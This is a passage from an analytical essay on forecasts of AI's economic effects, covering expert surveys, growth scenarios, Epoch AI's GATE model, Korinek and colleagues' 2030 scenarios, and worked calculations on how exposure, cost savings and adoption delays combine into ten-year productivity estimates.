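An economy can also reorganise through new firms replacing old ones. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that nearly all the productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones. An accounting firm founded in 2030 could design every procedure around AI from the start. It would still have to obtain licences and insurance and win clients' trust, but that might take five years instead of forty.

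Patel goes further in his December 2025 essay, arguing that slow adoption is mostly a sign of missing abilities. Companies hire people all the time, although a new employee takes months to train and may prove bad at the job. An AI that could read all of a firm's documents in minutes, and that other firms had already tested, should be easier to take on. On this view, firms are slow to adopt today's models because they have to rebuild their procedures around models that can't learn from experience.

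This is probably the best answer for someone who accepts Erdil's argument, because it suggests that new abilities would themselves speed up adoption. But it depends on learning on the job, which AI still largely lacks. It also leaves out the fact that laws and contracts already fit human employees. If an accountant makes an expensive mistake, it is roughly clear who pays, but there is no such custom yet for an AI that signs off accounts on its own.

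Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades therefore seems plausible for hospitals and courts, but too long for software or for services that new firms can offer online. How much AI adds to output by 2035 will depend partly on which of these fields the new abilities suit.

### What economists expect if AI learns almost everything

Forecasts of AI's economic effect usually combine a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how that would affect the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked about the two separately. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public, according to *How fast is AI going to develop?*. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

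Each respondent gave overall forecasts for the US economy, then forecasts for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
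- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and writes prize-worthy books. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that economists on average gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, but only a 14% chance of rapid progress. An ability counted only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. In every group surveyed, the median overall forecast was economic growth of 2.5% a year, slightly above the roughly 2% that official forecasters expect.

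Even in the rapid-progress scenario, the economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year. The United States grew at about that rate for long periods after the Second World War, without robots that could work in any factory. In the same scenario, the economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

#### Whether disagreement is about AI or about the economy

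Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they expect different economic effects from very capable AI, and much less because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. For example, suppose two economists both expect 3.5% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Their average forecasts are 2.15% and 2.45%, a gap of 0.3 percentage points. If both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring 2.5% growth and the other 8%, their forecasts are 2.1% and 3.2%, a gap of 1.1 points.

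If Karger and colleagues are right, economists would barely change their growth forecasts even if Erdil persuaded them that AI will gain many new abilities.

They contrast their result with the view of economist Tom Cunningham, who thinks people disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists published estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth, which range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in a model from Epoch AI.

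Both views could be correct, because they concern different sets of forecasts. The estimates in Cunningham's table are based on very different assumptions about what AI will be able to do, which must explain much of the difference between them. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks over ten years, whereas Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% by assuming that AI can do every task within twenty years. Karger and colleagues removed this source of disagreement by giving everyone the same scenarios, and most of their experts expected moderate growth in all of them.

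#### Whether respondents believed the scenario

Their result depends on respondents having imagined the rapid scenario literally, and there are reasons to doubt that they did. The researchers told them to pick whichever scenario fitted best on balance, even if some abilities advanced faster than others, so an economist could have pictured very capable software with clumsy robots and still called it rapid progress. Someone who gives a scenario a 14% chance may also not have thought much about what living in it would be like.

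A careful respondent could accept the whole scenario and still forecast modest growth. The scenario describes what AI can do, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and practical difficulties could delay its use. Some respondents mentioned unrest, war or large numbers of people leaving the workforce.

If a robot costs exactly as much as the worker it replaces, the employer saves nothing by switching. Jones and Tonetti prove a version of this in their model, where switching to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first. The gains come later, as the machine improves faster than people do. This could explain slow growth around 2030, but it is a much weaker explanation for slow growth in 2050, because robots would have had twenty years to get cheaper by then.

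The researchers could ask a follow-up question about what share of working hours AI and robots would take over by 2040 if progress were rapid. Respondents who answered 10% would be forecasting slow adoption, while those who answered 80% and still expected 3.5% growth would be assuming that bottlenecks limit growth.

Discussion alone seems unlikely to settle the matter. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked for the chance of world growth above 15% in any year before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%. After the groups read each other's arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the AI experts' stayed at 25%. In a later project, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, and their forecasts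 didn't converge either. The article attributes this to weak arguments on both sides, which leave people with their initial beliefs.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas believe that AI's abilities are already exploding, and they still think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that such growth would require all of the following:

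1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on the things AI produces, instead of shifting their money to messy jobs, personal services and scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

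They consider growth of 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, though they don't present it as a forecast. They recommend thinking about how rich a country will be before considering growth rates. Doubling income in fifteen years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and increasing it tenfold in that time takes 16.6%.

The same exercise shows that Moll and Imas are close to Erdil. An economy that grows at 4% to 5% for ten years ends up between 21% and 34% larger than it would at 2%. Nearly all the estimates based on today's tasks are well below that. Erdil led the work on Epoch AI's model, but according to a remark Cunningham quotes, he doesn't personally predict that US growth will average 30% over the next ten years. Someone can therefore reject double-digit growth and still agree with Erdil that forecasts based on current abilities are much too low.

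Double-digit growth may be more likely than a list of five conditions makes it look. If each condition had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be only 17%. But they aren't independent, because AI that could automate research would probably also automate much other work, and high profits from automation would encourage firms to invest. Double-digit growth also may not need all five.

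Automation may not have to cover the whole economy, for instance. In the model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, depending on how much the remaining tasks limit output. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reports a simulation with a different model, in which AI can never do more than a fixed share of tasks. Growth peaks at 12% when that share is 40%, and at 23% when it is 60%. These results weaken the theoretical case for the first condition. But with the 40% limit, double-digit growth lasts only from 2044 to 2049, later than the period Moll and Imas discuss.

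Researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, are much more optimistic about scarce materials. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could expand if labour were free. It concludes that output could double roughly every year, with no hard limit from raw materials. However, free labour in mines and factories requires very capable robots, and robots still struggle with household chores. The estimate is therefore more relevant to what could follow full automation than to the next decade.

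The argument about spending on personal services is harder to dismiss. People may want a human nanny or priest however good the machines are, and as other things get cheaper, these services will take up more of their budgets. If AI also creates new products, measured growth becomes even harder to predict. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) that theory alone can't tell us whether GDP growth would speed up. GDP could rise slowly while people's lives improved a great deal, in which case Moll and Imas would be right about GDP growth.

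If wages fall because machines do the work, there will probably still be enough buyers, because the income goes to the machines' owners, who can spend it or invest in more machines. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, growth reaches 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. A sudden fall in wages could still cause a long recession if owners held on to their money, and governments might respond by restricting automation.

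Investors already seem to expect a lot of growth. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) work backwards from AI investment to estimate long-run growth of about 7% a year, with large risks in both directions. This is above the 4% to 5% baseline but below 10%. However, investors have often been wrong about new technologies.

Cyberattacks alone would have to do enormous damage to keep output growing slowly. If the economy would otherwise grow by 15% a year, new attacks could cut output by 4% every year and growth would still be about 10%. A single attack that shut down the banks or the electricity grid for weeks could do more harm, partly because firms might then disconnect AI from the systems that make it productive.

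The bottleneck argument also applies to research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which surveys this literature, notes Benjamin Jones's point that a few steps of the research process can limit the whole if AI doesn't speed them up. A drug company could design a thousand molecules in an afternoon and still wait years for clinical trial results. Erdil and Besiroglu can answer that growth may come from adding digital workers instead of better technology. That answer avoids the condition about research, but it relies more heavily on the one about automation.

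Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $240,000 that US output per person will never grow by 15% within a year before the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 on the other side, according to the terms reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if growth that fast has a 20% chance of happening. But they might accept a small expected loss to make a point, or demand better odds because $240,000 would matter less to them in an economy growing that fast.

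## What a ten-year estimate has to include

Acemoglu holds exposure, the profitable share and the cost saving constant for ten years. Anyone who takes Erdil's argument seriously has to let them change, and has to find room for effects that Acemoglu leaves out. For any one group of tasks, such as drafting contracts or cleaning hotel rooms, the productivity gain at the end of the decade is roughly

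share of all work × share where AI pays × share of that switched to AI by then × cost saving

The full estimate is the sum of these gains for every group of tasks AI has learned to do, plus whatever AI contributes in other ways.

| Part | How it enters |
|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | Sets how much work the other inputs apply to, and grows over the decade |
| Cost saving per task | Multiplies that work, after subtracting the cost of the AI and of checking it |
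| Profitable share | Removes work where the saving doesn't cover the cost of switching |
| Arrival date of each ability | Sets the year in which a group of tasks joins the sum |
| Years left for adoption | Sets how much of the eventual gain appears before the decade ends |
| Physical work | Forms separate groups of tasks, with their own dates and equipment costs |
| New goods | Add output that has no earlier cost to compare with |
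| Effect on research | Raises yearly productivity growth across the economy |

The multiplication leaves out new goods. If AI helps a company develop a drug for a disease that nobody could treat, there is no old treatment to make cheaper. Patients gain a great deal, but if they pay for the drug by eating out less, GDP may hardly change at first.

Research raises GDP, but slowly. Suppose AI doubled general technical progress from 1% to 2% a year. Output at the end of the forecast would be about 5% higher if the doubling began five years earlier and about 3% higher if it began three years earlier, although the faster growth might continue for decades.

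### A task list that grows with computing power

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how AI and the world economy affect each other. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and algorithms. Developers use part of the resulting effective compute to train larger models, which can do more tasks, and the rest to run digital workers. These workers raise output, some of which pays for more chips.

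Three numbers determine how the list of automated tasks grows: the share of tasks already automated, the training compute at which AI can do every task, and the "FLOP gap". The gap is the number of orders of magnitude of compute between the level where the share starts to rise and the level where it reaches 100%. Within the gap, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same share of tasks.

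For example, Epoch AI cites a median estimate by Tom Davidson that AI able to do everything would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP to train, and puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The other inputs here are invented. Suppose AI does 10% of tasks today, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, and effective compute grows by six orders in ten years. The share starts to rise at 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, and each order of magnitude after that adds 90/8 = 11.25 percentage points. Training runs end the decade 3.7 orders above the starting point, so the share of tasks AI can do is

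10% + 3.7 × 11.25% ≈ 52%

With a gap of four orders of magnitude, the share would not start to rise until 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. It would still be 10% after ten years, even though full automation requires the same computing power in both cases. Epoch AI associates a small gap with rapid automation, which is correct once the share has started to rise. But when a forecast has a fixed end date, a small gap can mean that AI gains no new abilities before that date.

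GATE also estimates the computing power a digital worker needs to replace a person for a year, which by default is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP on the easiest task and 10<sup>24</sup> on the hardest. At the chip prices Epoch AI assumes for early 2025, the chips for one digital worker would cost a tenth of a cent on the easiest task and about a million dollars on the hardest. The total computing power Epoch AI assumes was available to run AI that year could have supported only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest task.

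Developers can sometimes reach a harder task early by letting a model use more computing power each time it runs. In GATE's default settings, a task that needs ten times more training compute than the best model has had takes a hundred times as much computing power to run. A new ability can therefore arrive several years before it is cheap enough to use, so a forecast needs a date for each.

The growth of the task list in GATE is still mostly an assumption. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single measure of effective compute can't separate improvements that reduce the compute needed for known tasks from those that make new tasks possible. The simulation therefore can't show whether extensions of current abilities or new abilities will contribute more.

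GATE applies the same rule to physical tasks as to office tasks. Its economy includes machines and buildings, but AI can do a plumber's work without anyone first designing or building a robot. The researchers considered treating physical work separately but decided that they lacked good measurements of its value and of what robots would need in order to do it.

In the published version of the simulation, the true automation curve always ends at 100%, even if the user makes the simulated investors doubt it. Users can therefore explore what would follow from full automation, but the simulation's growth figures aren't evidence that it will happen.

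GATE also assumes a single planner who invests for the benefit of everyone. It includes the time needed to build chips, but not the years firms might spend deciding whether to use them. Epoch AI warns that the simulation may be too optimistic because it ignores shortages of training data, and too cautious because it doesn't let AI speed up research outside chips and algorithms. It also leaves out new kinds of work, so its output isn't a complete ten-year estimate.

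### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) choose the length of the task list directly instead of calculating it from computing power. They wrote the paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of US work and that people used it in 10% of the cases where it could help. From there, both shares follow S-shaped curves to values the researchers chose for 2030.

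| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where people use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Each of the first three inputs at most triples between the modest and extreme scenarios, but together they raise the productivity gain about twentyfold. The paper shows what would follow if AI could affect half of all work by 2030, but the researchers assign no probability to this or any other scenario.

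Acemoglu's 0.66% is comparable only to the TFP row of the scenarios. GDP rises by more than TFP because AI takes over work people used to do, which creates demand for computers and other capital. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would be without AI. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the extra capital adds roughly five and a half percentage points to GDP, more than the productivity gain does. Slightly higher unemployment lowers GDP by about half a point.

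The size of this effect depends on how readily investors supply capital, which nobody has measured for AI. In the extreme scenario, the same technology raises GDP 21% above the path without AI if capital is hard to obtain and 43% above it if investors supply any amount at the usual return.

#### Robots, research and new work

Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, and they stop at 2030 largely for that reason. In their model, AI directly affects only what they call cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4% of workers. In the extreme scenario, wages in these occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other occupations end up 33.6% higher. The 33.6% rise depends on builders and cleaners facing no competition from robots while the rest of the economy becomes much richer.

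The division between the two groups is also rough. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a general reader's guide to the scenarios, names nursing as work that displaced programmers might move into. But the paper counts healthcare practitioners, including nurses, as cognitive workers. Its S-curve eventually covers everything nurses do, including bathing patients, which Anthropic gives as an example of something AI can't do. This matters little by 2030 but would matter in a longer forecast.

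AI's effect on research is small in all three scenarios because of how the researchers model it. Research receives a share of GDP, so its budget grows only as much as the economy does. If GDP is 5% higher, TFP growth rises from 1% a year to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. Better research also doesn't speed up AI progress in the model, except as far as the researchers' chosen inputs already include this effect. They call the result a likely lower bound, and Anthropic reports that more than one outside economist thought it might be too low.

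The model includes new kinds of work but leaves out the gain from new goods. In the modest scenario, one new task for people appears for every two that AI automates. These tasks move income back to workers but add no extra value of their own. They lower GDP somewhat, because work that stays with people creates less demand for capital.

#### What happens after 2030

The scenarios cover only three and a half years from mid-2026, so the modest one is not a modest forecast for the decade. If its curves continued unchanged until mid-2036, AI would be able to affect about 34% of work, and people would use it in about 53% of those cases. By the paper's approximation, TFP would then be 3.2% higher, nearly five times Acemoglu's figure.

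Korinek and colleagues don't make this projection, and it depends heavily on the shape of their curves. Both curves keep rising until AI can affect all the work in cognitive occupations and people always use it for that work, while Acemoglu's inputs stay constant. Two forecasts can therefore look similar in 2030 and imply very different economies a few years later.

### Raising one input or all of them

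Acemoglu's inputs of 20%, 23% and 14.4% also show how much each part affects the estimate. The higher values below are invented for illustration.

| Change | Calculation | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 | 0.66% |
| Exposure rises to 60% | 0.60 × 0.23 × 0.144 | 2.0% |
| Profitable share rises to 80% | 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.144 | 2.3% |
| Cost saving rises to 50% | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.50 | 2.3% |
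| All three rise | 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 | 24% |

Halving the cost of 48% of all work is too large a change for simple multiplication. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the cost of producing a unit of output falls to

0.5<sup>0.48</sup> ≈ 0.717

of its old level, so productivity rises by 1/0.717 − 1, or about 39%. Bottleneck tasks reduce this, though not by very much here. The gain is about 35% with an elasticity of 0.5 and 32% if people need all tasks in fixed proportions. Bottlenecks would matter more if AI made the work almost free.

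Raising exposure from 20% to 60% adds only 1.3 percentage points if the other two inputs keep Acemoglu's values. If the profitable share is already 80% and the saving 50%, the same rise adds 16 points. Increasing the number of exposed tasks therefore adds most if AI is also cheap and reliable enough for firms to use it widely.

Nothing guarantees that new abilities will be as useful as old ones. Suppose the original 20% of work reaches the higher values, but the 40% that AI has newly learned stays at 23% profitable with a 14.4% saving. The gain is then

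0.20 × 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.093

or 9.3%. Extensions account for 8 points of this and new abilities for only 1.3, even though the new abilities cover twice as much work. Erdil's claim that most of the gain will come from new abilities therefore needs more than a long list of them. In this example, new abilities contribute more than extensions only if the profitable share times the saving is above 20% on the new tasks, half of what it is on the old ones.

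A 50% saving is also a demanding assumption, because wages make up only 53.5% of costs in the work Acemoglu counts as exposed to AI. Halving total costs through labour alone would mean removing about 93% of the labour. An assistant that helps people work faster is unlikely to save that much. The AI would have to do nearly the whole task with very little checking, or also cut other costs, such as office space.

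### Abilities that arrive late in the decade

A valuable ability can add little to a ten-year estimate if it arrives near the end of the period. Suppose firms take ten years to adopt each new ability and switch the same amount of work every year. If an ability arrives at the end of year seven, firms will have switched 30% of the work by the end of year ten. If full adoption would raise productivity by 8%, the gain by then would be 30% of that, or 2.4%.

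| Arrives at the end of | Switched by year ten | Gain by year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 100% | 8.0% |
| Year 3 | 70% | 5.6% |
| Year 7 | 30% | 2.4% |
| Year 9 | 10% | 0.8% |

These inputs are invented too, and the straight line probably overstates how much firms will use abilities that arrive late, because adoption usually starts slowly, while a few firms work out how to use the technology, and speeds up later. But some abilities will spread faster than others. If firms needed only five years to switch over, they would have switched 60% of the work by year ten, twice as much as in the table.

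If new abilities arrive evenly over the decade and each takes ten years to spread, firms will on average have switched half of the eventual work to AI by the end of the decade. The 16 points that new abilities add in the most optimistic case above would shrink to about 8. Someone could accept Erdil's view of what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still halve their estimate of its effect on that year's output.

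Robots make the delay longer because factories have to build them. Suppose manufacturers make 100,000 capable robots in the first year and double production every year, which would be very fast for a new kind of machine. If the first ones arrive at the end of year seven, there will be 700,000 by the end of year ten. Epoch AI puts the world's labour force at about 3.6 billion. Even if each robot did the work of several people, their physical work would hardly affect the ten-year total.

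An estimate should therefore report growth in the final year as well as the total gain, since a government planning pensions or power stations would want to know about growth that continues past year ten. In the example of an ability that arrives in year seven, productivity is only 2.4% higher by year ten, but it is rising by 0.8 points a year and will keep doing so for another seven years.

### The mean and the median

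Forecasters don't know which of these cases will happen, so they have to combine them somehow. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all three inputs rise and productivity increases by 39%, and a 70% chance that only one rises and the gain is 2.3%. These probabilities are invented as well. The mean is

0.30 × 39% + 0.70 × 2.3% ≈ 13%

but the median is 2.3%, because the smaller gain is more likely than not. Neither number is wrong. An economist who reports 2.3% and a technologist who reports 13% could agree on every probability, and neither would be describing an outcome they expect to be typical if they treated 13% as the likely result. An estimate has to say which one it reports, and preferably give the probabilities too.

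The median can also stay the same when opinion changes a lot. If the chance of the 39% outcome rose from 30% to 45%, the mean would rise from about 13% to 19%, but the median would stay at 2.3%. At 55%, the median would jump to 39%. Many surveys publish only median forecasts, which can make it look as if new evidence had little effect on experts when it changed their views considerably.

Averaging each input before multiplying is also a mistake. If two cases are equally likely, one with Acemoglu's inputs and one with all three higher values, simple multiplication gives gains of 0.66% and 24%, which average about 12%. Averaging the inputs first gives 40%, 51.5% and 32.2%, and multiplying those gives only 6.6%. That result is too low because the high values tend to occur together. More reliable AI would probably do more tasks, save more on each and pay for itself in more firms.

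Korinek and colleagues' survey of 10,980 US adults shows how much the method can matter. It asked, among other things, what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When the researchers ran each person's answers through their model, the median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI, and the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. Anthropic's guide gives 10% for the typical respondent. The figures probably differ because the guide runs the model on the median answer to each question, and perhaps no respondent gave that combination of answers.

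### What should change each input

Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. The three scenarios start from the same point and mostly separate after 2027, so GDP won't distinguish them for a while, and Axios notes that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs. The share of work people do with AI should be more informative. In the paper, it rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 2% at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one.

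The task list should grow when AI starts to succeed at a kind of work it used to fail at, measured on the same tasks with the same scoring. Data on use are a poor substitute. Korinek and colleagues base their figure of 14% on the tasks people use Claude for at work, counting assistance as half. If more accountants tried Claude for something it could already do, that figure would rise without any new ability. It would be too low if AI learned a task that nobody had yet thought of giving it.

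The cost saving should be measured by what a firm spends on a finished job, including corrections and the time people spend checking. Korinek and colleagues start from savings of 26% to 36% per use, based on trials and leading firms. Estimates from people's conversations with Claude imply about 80%. If firms' total costs per job began to fall by anything near 80%, the estimate of the saving should rise sharply. If staff finished their drafts faster but the firm needed just as many hours per client, the estimate should fall.

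The estimate of the profitable share should rise if firms, especially small ones, keep paying for AI after a trial at prices that cover the provider's costs. It should fall if they cancel, or if providers raise prices and customers return to doing the work by hand. A drop in the price of running a model is weaker evidence, because that price may be a small part of a firm's cost of switching.

The share of work done with AI is a more useful measure of adoption than the share of firms using it. Firms that used AI in late 2025 employed 32% of US workers, but Korinek and colleagues assume that people used it in only 10% of the cases where it could help. A better survey would ask firms how many of last month's contracts or invoices they handled with AI. If firms took three years instead of ten to go from first use to routine use, abilities that arrive late in the decade would have a much larger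 effect within the ten years.

Estimated arrival dates need revising even when no new ability has appeared. If adoption takes ten years, each year without an ability removes a tenth of its eventual gain from a forecast with a fixed end date. For example, if AI still couldn't run a project for a month by 2031, that ability could contribute at most half of its eventual gain by 2036.

For physical work, the relevant evidence is whether customers pay by the hour for robots to work in buildings the robots have never been in, what the hourly price is, and how many robots factories can make. The estimate should include new goods when firms sell products they couldn't have made without AI, but only to the extent that people spend more in total or official price statistics record the improvement.

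The research input should rise if products reach the market sooner. In medicine, a shorter usual time from discovering a drug to completing its clinical trials would be strong evidence.
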